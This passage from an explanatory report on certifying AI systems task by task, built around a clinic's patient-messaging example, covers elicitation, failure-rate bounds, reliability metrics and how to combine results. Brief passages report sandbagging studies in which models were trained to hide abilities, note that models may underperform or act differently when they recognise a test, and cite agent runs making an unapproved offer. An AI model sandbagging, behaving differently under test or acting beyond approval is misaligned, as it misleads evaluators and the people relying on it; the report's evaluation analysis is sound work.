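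Later work on prompts found smaller and less regular effects. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) asked models each question in a difficult science test 100 times. Changes such as a more polite tone made a real difference to individual questions but almost none to the overall score, while formatting mattered consistently. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tried another prompt on four models. It raised GPT-4o's factual accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3%, but added only 5.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 0.3. With about 100 questions per model, the three smaller differences could easily be chance. Still, a clinic shouldn't assume that a prompt that worked on its old model will help the new one. The AI Security Institute likewise finds that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

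Telling a model which profession it belongs to now seems to add little. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared profession-specific prompts with a baseline three times on 280 questions and found differences of +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 percentage points. Those written questions included all the information the model needed. In a clinic, better wording can't supply a blood result that the system has never seen, so a clinic with a week for elicitation should probably spend most of it giving the system access to the right records.

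Training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities in tasks such as coding and mathematics, then tried to recover them with fine-tuning. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice tests took a few hundred. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave worse results, however many the researchers used. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found that one correct demonstration restored full performance in models made to underperform, while prompting was unreliable. Training sometimes improved models that hadn't been made to underperform too, so a gain after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability.

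These results matter more for danger assessments than for licences. An ability that appears only after fine-tuning doesn't help a clinic unless the clinic plans to run the fine-tuned version, in which case it should test that version.

A test result may not reflect how a model behaves at work if the model deliberately underperforms or behaves differently because it has recognised the test. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This is a good reason to use real messages and make the test resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

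### Tuning on some cases and testing on others

Elicitation can also make a system look more reliable than it is, because the best of many prompts may have scored well by chance. Suppose the clinic tries 20 prompts on the same 50 kidney-dosing messages, and every prompt has a true serious-failure rate of 10%. Each prompt then has about a 3.4% chance of producing no more than one failure in 50. If the prompts fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. That prompt would appear to fail on 2% of messages or fewer, although it is no better than the rest. Real prompts tend to fail on the same messages, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

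The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of cases and report results on another that nobody has looked at. The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends a handful of cases for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

Those proportions suit a large benchmark better than a licensing test. If the clinic has collected 300 kidney-dosing messages, it would have only 60 to 90 for the final test, too few to support a 1% limit. The International Network itself notes that the number of examples in the tuning set usually matters more than their share of the data, so the clinic could tune on 50 messages and keep 250 for the final test.

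### Measuring reliability

Even a clean test usually gives only one number, the share of cases the system got right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds twelve measures designed for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools. The measures fall into four groups and draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

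| Group | What the tester does | What the measures capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task several times | Whether the outcome, the actions, their order and the cost stay the same |
| Robustness | Rewords requests, makes tools fail, changes data formats | How much of the normal accuracy survives |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is after each task | Whether its confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
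| Safety | Checks the record of each task against a list of rules | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do |

The outcome measure scores an agent's consistency on a task separately from its accuracy. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same each time. That result is still useful to a certifier, who can leave the task out of the licence.

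The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations in 1%. A clinic would not consider these two agents equally safe, so it should ask for the frequency and severity separately. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

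Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. But they were still inconsistent from run to run, and on GAIA they were no better at telling their own successes from their failures. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. That last weakness should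 worry a clinic most, because patients word the same request for a repeat prescription in different ways.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model to judge safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released several stronger models since the newest ones in the study came out.

### One success and eight in a row

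Repeated runs matter because a system can succeed once by luck. Take the clinic's kidney-dosing messages, on which the system avoids serious failure 80% of the time. That 80% is compatible with very different behaviour when the clinic sends each message eight times:

| How the failures are spread | Success in one run | At least one success in eight | Success in all eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every message has a 20% chance of failure | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
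| Half the messages never fail, half fail 40% of the time | 80% | almost 100% | 51% |
| One message in five always fails | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first row comes from 0.8⁸ = 0.17. The second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁸ = 0.51.

If the system answers each message once, all three patterns harm the same number of patients, so the 17% does not predict how often the clinic will get a good reply. The patterns differ in how predictable the failures are. In the third, a pharmacist could look for what the failing messages have in common, perhaps that the patients are on dialysis, but in the first there is no common feature to find. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser's team wrote for the US standards institute, therefore recommends reporting both the average and how much each task's results vary between runs.

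Recent agents fall somewhere between these patterns. In November, *CoworkerBench* (2026) reported that the best agent tested, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of everyday office tasks in a single run. On the 94 tasks it attempted three times, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% but every time on only 50.0%. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the task prohibited, which a single successful run would not have revealed. In one of these tasks, some runs made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

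Consistency also varies between kinds of task, so the clinic can't measure it once for the whole role. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.3-Flash on multi-stage analysis. In one group of 48 tasks, the model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of the tasks, and all three times on 31%. It failed every attempt at the 18 tasks in another group.

There is some evidence that the newest models are catching up. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each:

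| Model | Success in one run | Estimated success in all 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

If a model always failed on the same tasks, its success rate across all 20 runs would equal its single-run rate. GPT-5.2's all-20 rate was about a quarter of its single-run rate, and GPT-6 Astra's was about 80%, so consistency improved far more than accuracy between these two OpenAI models. This is one benchmark, and other recent models did much worse on it. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated rate for all 20 runs was 17.6%. A buyer who looked only at the best attempts would have picked one of the least dependable systems. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs and second on all 20.

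### When members of the public use the system

All of these tests leave out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of an illness as if it were their own, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Three groups consulted a chatbot, each with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

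When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

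The transcripts show that the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Users often left out information the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only partial information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones for their final answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

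Cheaper tests without human participants would not have predicted how people performed when using the models. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

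The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are obsolete. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully. A newer system that asked good follow-up questions could recover much of the first loss. The second loss depends on how people read and weigh advice, so a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily fix it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release, and the later benchmarks don't replace that testing.

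The clinic's definition of a serious failure leaves out correct replies that patients misunderstand. Before licensing the system to write to patients about doses, the clinic should have some patients read its replies and explain what they would take, and when.

### What a certificate must specify

A test result belongs to a configuration, so the certificate has to describe that configuration in enough detail for someone else to recognise it. For the clinic's prescription renewals, it might read like this:

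| Item | Example entry | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the company that serves it and the reasoning setting | An update or a cheaper setting changes the answers |
| Prompt | The full instructions, with a version number | Someone adds a line about tone and changes the medical advice |
| Tools | Read access to current prescriptions and blood results from the past year | The connection fails and the system answers without the results |
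| Users | Adult outpatients writing in English | Parents start asking about their children's medicines |
| Supervision | A nurse approves every renewal before it goes out | The clinic drops the approval step to save time |

The company that serves the model belongs on the list because, as the International Network points out, two providers can offer the same underlying model with materially different abilities. One may, for example, compress the model to save money or limit how much text it can read at once. Even with a provider's settings fixed and randomness set to zero, answers can vary from run to run. The certificate should therefore record how many times the tester ran each case, as well as the settings.

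Users and supervision are easier to forget than other parts of the configuration because they aren't part of the software. A certificate based on messages that nurses wrote covers only use by nurses. If the clinic opens the same system to patients, it has changed the configuration, just as it would by changing the model, and needs to test again.

How good a system has to be depends on how it is supervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system. A clinic that tests with a nurse approving each reply is measuring the nurse and the system together, and the result holds only while she has time to read the replies. If she approved 20 replies an hour during the test and has to approve 100 afterwards, the certificate no longer covers how the clinic uses the system.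 The entry for supervision should therefore state who reviews the replies, what they can see and how many they handle in an hour.

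## How many test cases a certificate needs

With the configuration fixed, the clinic can run its test and count the serious failures. No failures in 30 cases is much weaker evidence than no failures in 3,000, and the certificate has to include a number that reflects this difference, usually an upper bound on the failure rate.

### A test with no failures

Suppose the system's true serious-failure rate on a task type is p. If the clinic draws n cases at random and they fail independently of each other, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1% of cases gets through 100 of them without a failure 37% of the time, so 100 clean cases don't rule out a rate of 1%. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

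(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. U first drops below 1% at 299 clean cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public tests of whether models give harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect record on a test with 313 prompts. The largest test reviewed had 2,100 prompts, and a perfect record on it gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful answers.

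Even when each test is run at 95% confidence, far more than 5% of the certificates can be wrong. Suppose a certifier tests 100 task types with 299 cases each. Ten have a true failure rate of 0.2%, and the other 90 have a rate of 1%, which is just too high. On average, about 5.5 of the good ones and 4.5 of the bad ones would pass without a failure, so almost half of the certificates would be wrong even though the certifier had done every calculation correctly. A clinic that tries many products and licenses whichever passes should therefore ask for more than 95% confidence.

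### Five task types at the clinic

If the clinic tested 299 messages drawn at random from its log, about six would concern kidney doses. With its 20% failure rate on these messages, the system would pass all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Passing all six is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well the system handles the clinic's most dangerous task.

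Testing each of the five task types on 299 separate cases takes 1,495 cases in total. If a clinician needs three minutes to grade each reply, grading takes about 75 hours, and finding enough of the rarer messages takes additional time.

Five separate tests also create five chances to approve a task type by mistake. If every task type were just over the limit, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The clinic can keep the chance of any mistaken approval below 5% by allowing each test only a 1% chance of one. This works even if mistaken approvals tend to happen together, because the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Each task type then needs 459 clean cases, for a total of 2,295.

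The clinic could avoid the extra cases by licensing all five task types or none. It would then approve the system by mistake only if every bad task type passed its own test, and a single bad type passes at most 5% of the time. But per-task certification is attractive mainly because it lets deployers license task types separately, so most of them will need the larger tests.

### Allowing some failures

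Good systems can also fail a test that permits no failures. Prescription renewals, with a true serious-failure rate of 0.2%, would get through 299 cases without a failure only 55% of the time. Appointments would pass 74% of the time and laboratory results 22%. All three are within the clinic's 1% limit, but they would all pass only 9% of the time.

A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same limit. If k of the n cases fail, the upper bound U is the rate at which a result that good or better would happen only 5% of the time:

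Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With k = 0 this becomes the earlier formula. Statisticians call U the Clopper–Pearson bound, and one failure in 299 cases raises it from just under 1% to 1.6%. As *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out, the same formula gives the chance that a system with a given true failure rate will get its certificate, so the clinic can choose a test size before collecting any data. Every test in this table has at most a 5% chance of passing a task type with a true rate of 1%:

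| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 57% |
| 1,693 | 10 | over 99% | 77% |

Renewals are worth testing with 628 or 1,049 cases because they make up half the clinic's messages. Laboratory results would need far more cases for a reliable pass, because 0.5% is hard to distinguish from 1%. The clinic might do better to ask the developer to improve the system on that task first.

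The clinic has to choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose it plans for 299 clean cases, sees one failure, and then adds 174 cases to switch to the 473-case test. This gives a task type with a true failure rate of 1% a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies automated control policies in a simulator, notes that the exact bound holds for a test of any size, but only if the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. A simulator can reset before each trial to keep the cases independent, but a clinic's cases can affect one another or share a cause of failure. One patient may write five times about the same prescription, and a broken connection to the records may spoil every reply for a day.

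Real failures often come in clusters like this. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, studied how often self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. After they allowed for mileage and a steady trend, Waymo's monthly counts still varied about twice as much as independent events would. Given that much variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A clinic can reduce clustering in its sample by taking one message per patient and spreading the sample over several months.

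### Ways to use fewer cases

The easiest way to reduce the number of test cases is to leave out tasks the clinic doesn't want to license. Renewals and appointments together make up 75% of the messages, and testing only those two takes 598 cases at the minimum size.

Within a task type, the clinic can test a larger share of the high-risk cases. Suppose a tenth of renewals are for high-risk drugs. A random sample of 299 would contain about 30 of them, and if none failed, the upper bound for high-risk drugs would be 9.5%. If the clinic instead took 150 of its cases from that group, the bound would drop to 2%. But that would leave only 149 ordinary renewals, so the bound for all renewals would rise from 1% to 1.8%. It would stay at 1% only if the clinic could assume that ordinary renewals fail no more often than high-risk ones.

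Engineers routinely assume that whatever passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Stress tests work on beams because a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Evidence that AI systems can fail at easy tasks after solving hard ones weakens the assumption further. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on risky conditions, mainly to learn how a system degrades and whether anyone can catch the failure. That's a good reason to test those conditions, but the clinic still needs ordinary cases to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

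Adaptive testing chooses each case based on earlier results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that a question reveals most about a system's ability when the system has an even chance of getting it right. Such a question carries about 25 times as much information as one the system answers correctly 99% of the time. Adaptive testing is therefore an efficient way to place systems on a scale of ability. But to turn the result into a failure rate for ordinary messages, the clinic would have to assume that one scale of difficulty fits all of them. Even the predictor of Zhou and colleagues, which uses 18 scales, was off by about 4 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

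A simpler kind of adaptive testing doesn't need this assumption. Under the plan with 1,049 cases, the clinic can stop testing at the sixth failure, because that already rules out approval. Kidney dosing would reach its sixth failure after about 30 cases and drug interactions after about 300. The whole programme would take roughly 3,500 cases instead of 5,245, with no extra risk of a mistaken approval.

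Simulated cases help most with rare events. If one message in 20,000 reports an overdose, the clinic would need six million real messages to collect 300 examples, but a nurse and a language model could write 300 in a week. The resulting bound applies only to messages like the ones they wrote. Real patients may write differently, and in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. Pan and colleagues also argue that simulated tests of agents need confirmation from field data before they can support claims about failure rates.

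Variations on real messages can also inflate the count. If the clinic rewrites each of 30 messages in ten ways and the ten versions tend to succeed or fail together, the test is worth closer to 30 cases than 300, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%. Running the same message ten times inflates the count in the same way.

Automated grading saves clinicians' time but doesn't reduce the number of test cases needed. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to other systems' answers. A model acting as judge may consistently give higher scores to one system's style, and this bias doesn't average out over more questions. On one well-known benchmark, two judges scoring 30 questions distinguished the systems as reliably as one judge scoring 77. A single judge could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability, however many questions it scored.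 The size of the problem depends on the judges. When the panel included only current models, a single judge could meet that higher standard on three of the four question sets.

Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed the problem, although the first answer won 8.6 percentage points more often. But a certifier needs to know whether an answer is dangerous, and the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

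For a certificate, the worst error an automated grader can make is to miss a serious failure. If the grader misses 30% of them, a test in which it finds none needs 427 cases instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. The clinic would have to measure the grader's miss rate separately, on replies that clinicians had already marked as serious failures. False alarms matter less, because a clinician can check every reply the grader flags. The calculation fails if the grader is weak in the same places as the system, since it could then miss nearly all of the failures on one task. Clinicians should therefore grade a random sample of replies from every task type, including some the grader passed.

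### Pooling related task types

A hierarchical model is a more ambitious way to reduce the number of test cases needed. It treats the failure rates of the task types as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results. The estimate for each task type then depends partly on results from the others, especially when that type has few cases of its own.

Suppose the clinic has good estimates of the failure rate for every task type except kidney dosing, and the four known rates average 0.7%. Under a simple model fitted to their spread, those rates are equivalent to having already seen 100 cases of any further task type, with 0.7 failures among them. If the new task type really is similar to the others, about 140 cases without a failure would be enough to bring the upper bound below 1%, instead of 299.

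Now the clinic tests six kidney-dosing messages:

| Result | Failure rate in the six cases alone | Estimate from the pooled model |
|---|---:|---:|
| No failures | 0% | 0.7 / 106 = 0.7% |
| One failure | 17% | 1.7 / 106 = 1.6% |

The true failure rate for kidney dosing is 20%. If all six messages are clean, the model's upper bound is 2.2%, while the upper bound from those six cases alone is 39%. Even after a failure, the model's estimate for kidney dosing is only slightly worse than average, because the other four task types gave no evidence that a rate of 20% was possible.

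More data would correct the model's estimate, which would be about 15% after 60 failures in 300 kidney-dosing messages. But a clinic with 300 cases has little need to borrow data from other task types. The clinic could use a model that allows for an occasional task type with a very high failure rate, but that model would borrow less, so the clinic would need more test cases. Although pooling works when task types differ moderately, it fails when one is far worse than the rest, which is what per-task certification is supposed to catch.

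A reasonable compromise is to test a few cases of every task type before pooling any. Testing 20 kidney-dosing messages would reveal at least one failure 99% of the time. Testing 20 drug-interaction messages would do so only 33% of the time, so this screen catches severe problems but often misses moderate ones. After the screen, the clinic could pool task types that involve the same steps, such as renewals of similar medicines, while still requiring a minimum number of cases for each.

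### General ability and particular tasks

How much the clinic can safely borrow depends on how general competence is. If system A beats system B by 10 points on every task, its whole lead is general. If A wins by 30 points on half the tasks and loses by 10 on the rest, its average lead is still 10 points, but that average predicts little about any one task. Statisticians measure this by dividing the variation in scores into components, including each system's general ability, each task's difficulty, and the interaction between system and task, which covers strengths and weaknesses that the other two don't explain. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, argue that evaluators should use statistical models of this kind to understand benchmark results.

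Studies from 2026 disagree about which component is larger. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 30,000 attempts at agent tasks. In its joint analysis of nine benchmarks, the interactions of models and scaffolds with particular tasks accounted for more variation than the general effects of models and scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a developer would ideally choose a model and scaffold for each task. But the balance differed between benchmarks. On GAIA, general differences between models accounted for about 4% of the variation and their interaction with tasks for about 10%. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the figures were 11% and 6%.

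How well a model's result on one benchmark predicts its results on others also depends on the kind of task. *DEPART* (2026) compared models across languages. In tests of language understanding, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. In reasoning, 46% of the variation came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that particular models did better or worse on particular benchmarks than their general ability would predict. A typical interaction changed a score by about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference in general ability.

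In the best-fitting analysis in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the choice of AI model accounted for the largest share of the explained variation, 45%, while the scaffold hardly mattered. In several simpler analyses of the same data, differences between tasks accounted for the largest share. These percentages therefore depend partly on the statistical model, and a certifier shouldn't treat them as constants.

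The type of task can explain little of the variation in results even when the system is dangerously weak at one type. In the clinic's table, task type explains only about 10% of the variation in serious failures, even though the system fails 100 times as often on kidney doses as on renewals. Kidney messages are too rare to contribute much to the total. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for configuring computer networks, the broad category of a task accounted for only 1.5% to 7.7% of the variation in scores, while differences between individual cases accounted for 33% to 86%. We can't conclude from those figures alone that the categories are safe to pool.

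More cases won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Hardy and colleagues found that existing benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For models apart from their scaffolds, reliability was 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. A certificate covers the whole combination, which is the easier case. But it also depends on an absolute failure rate, and Hardy and colleagues warn that reliable rankings don't guarantee reliable scores. A harder set of tasks can lower every system's score without changing their order. The clinic therefore has to estimate the failure rate from a sample of its own messages rather than from a leaderboard.

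### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so harmful that a limit of 1% would be far too high. If the clinic wanted to show that fewer than one reply in a million would kill a patient, it would need about three million test cases without a fatal reply. At three minutes each, grading them would take one clinician more than 80 years of full-time work.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to a failure would be ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

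Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones show up first and each later one takes longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that pace had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

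Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run without failure for a time t₀. They calculated that the chance of it running for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Similarly, a clinic that has seen 1,000 error-free replies and knows nothing else has only an even chance of getting another 1,000. To be confident of a much longer run, it would need other good reasons to trust the system before testing began.

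Butler and Finelli acknowledged that a system with infrequent inputs could be tested much faster than it runs in service. Flight software receives new inputs many times a second, but an AI system that answers messages receives them far less often and could answer a year's worth of the clinic's messages overnight. Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to determine whether each answer is correct. For medical advice, that takes far longer than producing the answer.

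Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with the impossibility results, which concern extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini themselves observed that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons fail fairly often. Similarly, in much of the work that deployers want to hand to AI, people make serious errors at rates that a few thousand cases can measure, so testing can provide most of the evidence for a certificate.

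For rarer failures, certifiers have to add other kinds of evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found limits in each:

- **A good record with similar products.** If a developer's last ten systems all met the standard, someone with no other information should put the chance that the next one will at 11/12, or 92%. That is far too low to support a claim of one in a million, and the new system may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.
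- **Separate parts that check each other.** If a checker misses 10% of errors, it would cut a failure rate of 1% to 0.1%, provided that it fails independently of the system it checks. In practice, inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) avoids the assumption by testing the assembled system from end to end and applying the exact bound to the results, but this brings back the need for a great many cases.
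- **Small changes to a proven design.** Engineers trust a new engine partly because most of it is old. An update to an AI model can change its behaviour on any task, so it's hard to know which changes are small.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can cover behaviour that no test would reach, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to be modest. Safety engineers present the combined evidence in a written argument. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for an explicit claim first, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Pan and colleagues propose that the document state the system's function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure,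 and the tests and their limits. They also propose that the evidence expire when the model or its tools change.

The clinic can also make a narrower claim that is easier to support. It can't show by testing that its AI system will never recommend a fatal dose, but it could put a short conventional program between the system and the patient, which blocks any dose above the maximum in a published table. An engineer could check that program completely. The check would not cover errors in the table, or doses below the maximum that are still too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

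## One certificate for the whole role or one for each task

Once the clinic has results for all five task types, it has to decide what to permit. It could issue one certificate for answering patients' messages or give a separate verdict on each task type. Separate verdicts suit uneven competence better. But patients don't sort their problems by task type, and whenever people keep part of the work, somebody has to transfer cases between them and the AI system.

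### Four ways to combine results

A single verdict needs a rule for combining the results, and different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same system.

The most common rule is the average weighted by task mix, which gave the clinic a serious-failure rate of 0.76%. This is the right number for predicting the clinic's total serious failures. But it lets good results on common tasks offset terrible ones on rare tasks, and it counts an error that makes a patient dizzy for a week the same as one that kills.

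A weighted sum of harm deals with the second problem. The clinic multiplies the number of failures on each task type by a score for the average harm they do, then adds up the results. Suppose its physicians choose a score of 1 for appointments and laboratory results, 2 for renewals, 5 for drug interactions and 10 for kidney dosing. In 100,000 messages, the system would do 5,100 points of harm, 78% of it through kidney dosing. Lowering the failure rate on kidney dosing from 20% to 19% would do as much good as eliminating every failure on renewals. *The benchmark trap*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that benchmarks usually weight all errors equally, although an operator's losses depend on its exposure to each case and the cost of each kind of error. The weakness of this rule is that it depends on the scores, and no test can show which scores are correct. If the physicians gave kidney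 dosing a 3 instead of a 10, its share of the harm would drop to 52%.

Under the weakest-task rule, a system passes only if every task type meets the limit. The CRAB-H profile for moving patients works this way, so accurate positioning can't make up for slow fall detection. The rule makes sense when a single action needs every ability. Under this rule, the clinic couldn't use the system for the 90,000 messages in every 100,000 that it handles within the limit, because it fails at tasks unrelated to booking appointments.

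In some work, each step uses the result of the one before. To renew a prescription, for example, the system has to identify the medicine, find the current dose, check the latest blood results and write the order. If errors at different steps are independent, the success rates multiply, so a system that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

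At such low error rates, independence matters less than one might expect. If the errors always fell on the same cases, such as patients with badly kept records, the chain would succeed 99% of the time. If no two errors fell on the same case, it would succeed 90% of the time, almost the same as with independent errors. Errors that one step passes on to the next are a bigger problem, and tests of single steps tend to miss them.

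In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of 690 office tasks and caused side effects in 1.9%. At those rates, over ten tasks in a row, it would have a 79% chance of completing them all and a 17% chance of causing at least one side effect. The benchmark's tasks don't form a chain, so this is only an illustration.

Because of the product rule, certifying a chain step by step also takes many more test cases than certifying it as a whole. To keep a ten-step chain's failure rate below 1%, each step has to fail on no more than about 0.1% of cases, and showing that takes almost 3,000 failure-free cases for each step. Testing the whole chain from end to end takes 299.

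### When the workplace differs from the benchmark

A developer usually publishes a benchmark average, and the benchmark's task mix is rarely the same as the buyer's. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that the resulting error is predictable. An organisation's losses exceed the benchmark's exactly when the tasks it uses most are the ones the system handles worst. The result is easiest to see as a weighted sum, in which wᵢ is a task type's share of the work, bᵢ its share of the benchmark and pᵢ its failure rate:

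workplace failure rate − benchmark failure rate = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × pᵢ

Suppose the developer of the clinic's system publishes a benchmark with equal numbers of questions on each task type, and a specialist kidney centre is thinking of buying the same system:

| Task type | Serious-failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share at the clinic | Share at the kidney centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Renewing prescriptions | 0.2% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
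| Appointments and forms | 0.1% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 0.5% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Checking drug interactions | 2% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Adjusting doses for kidney disease | 20% | 20% | 2% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.56% | 0.76% | 5.36% |

The benchmark error rate is six times the clinic's and slightly lower than the kidney centre's. At the kidney centre, the extra kidney-dosing work adds (0.25 − 0.20) × 20% = 1 percentage point to the error rate, and the other four types together reduce it by 0.2 points. Renewals are still the most common request there, so the tasks an organisation "uses most" have to mean those that make up a larger share of its work than of the benchmark.

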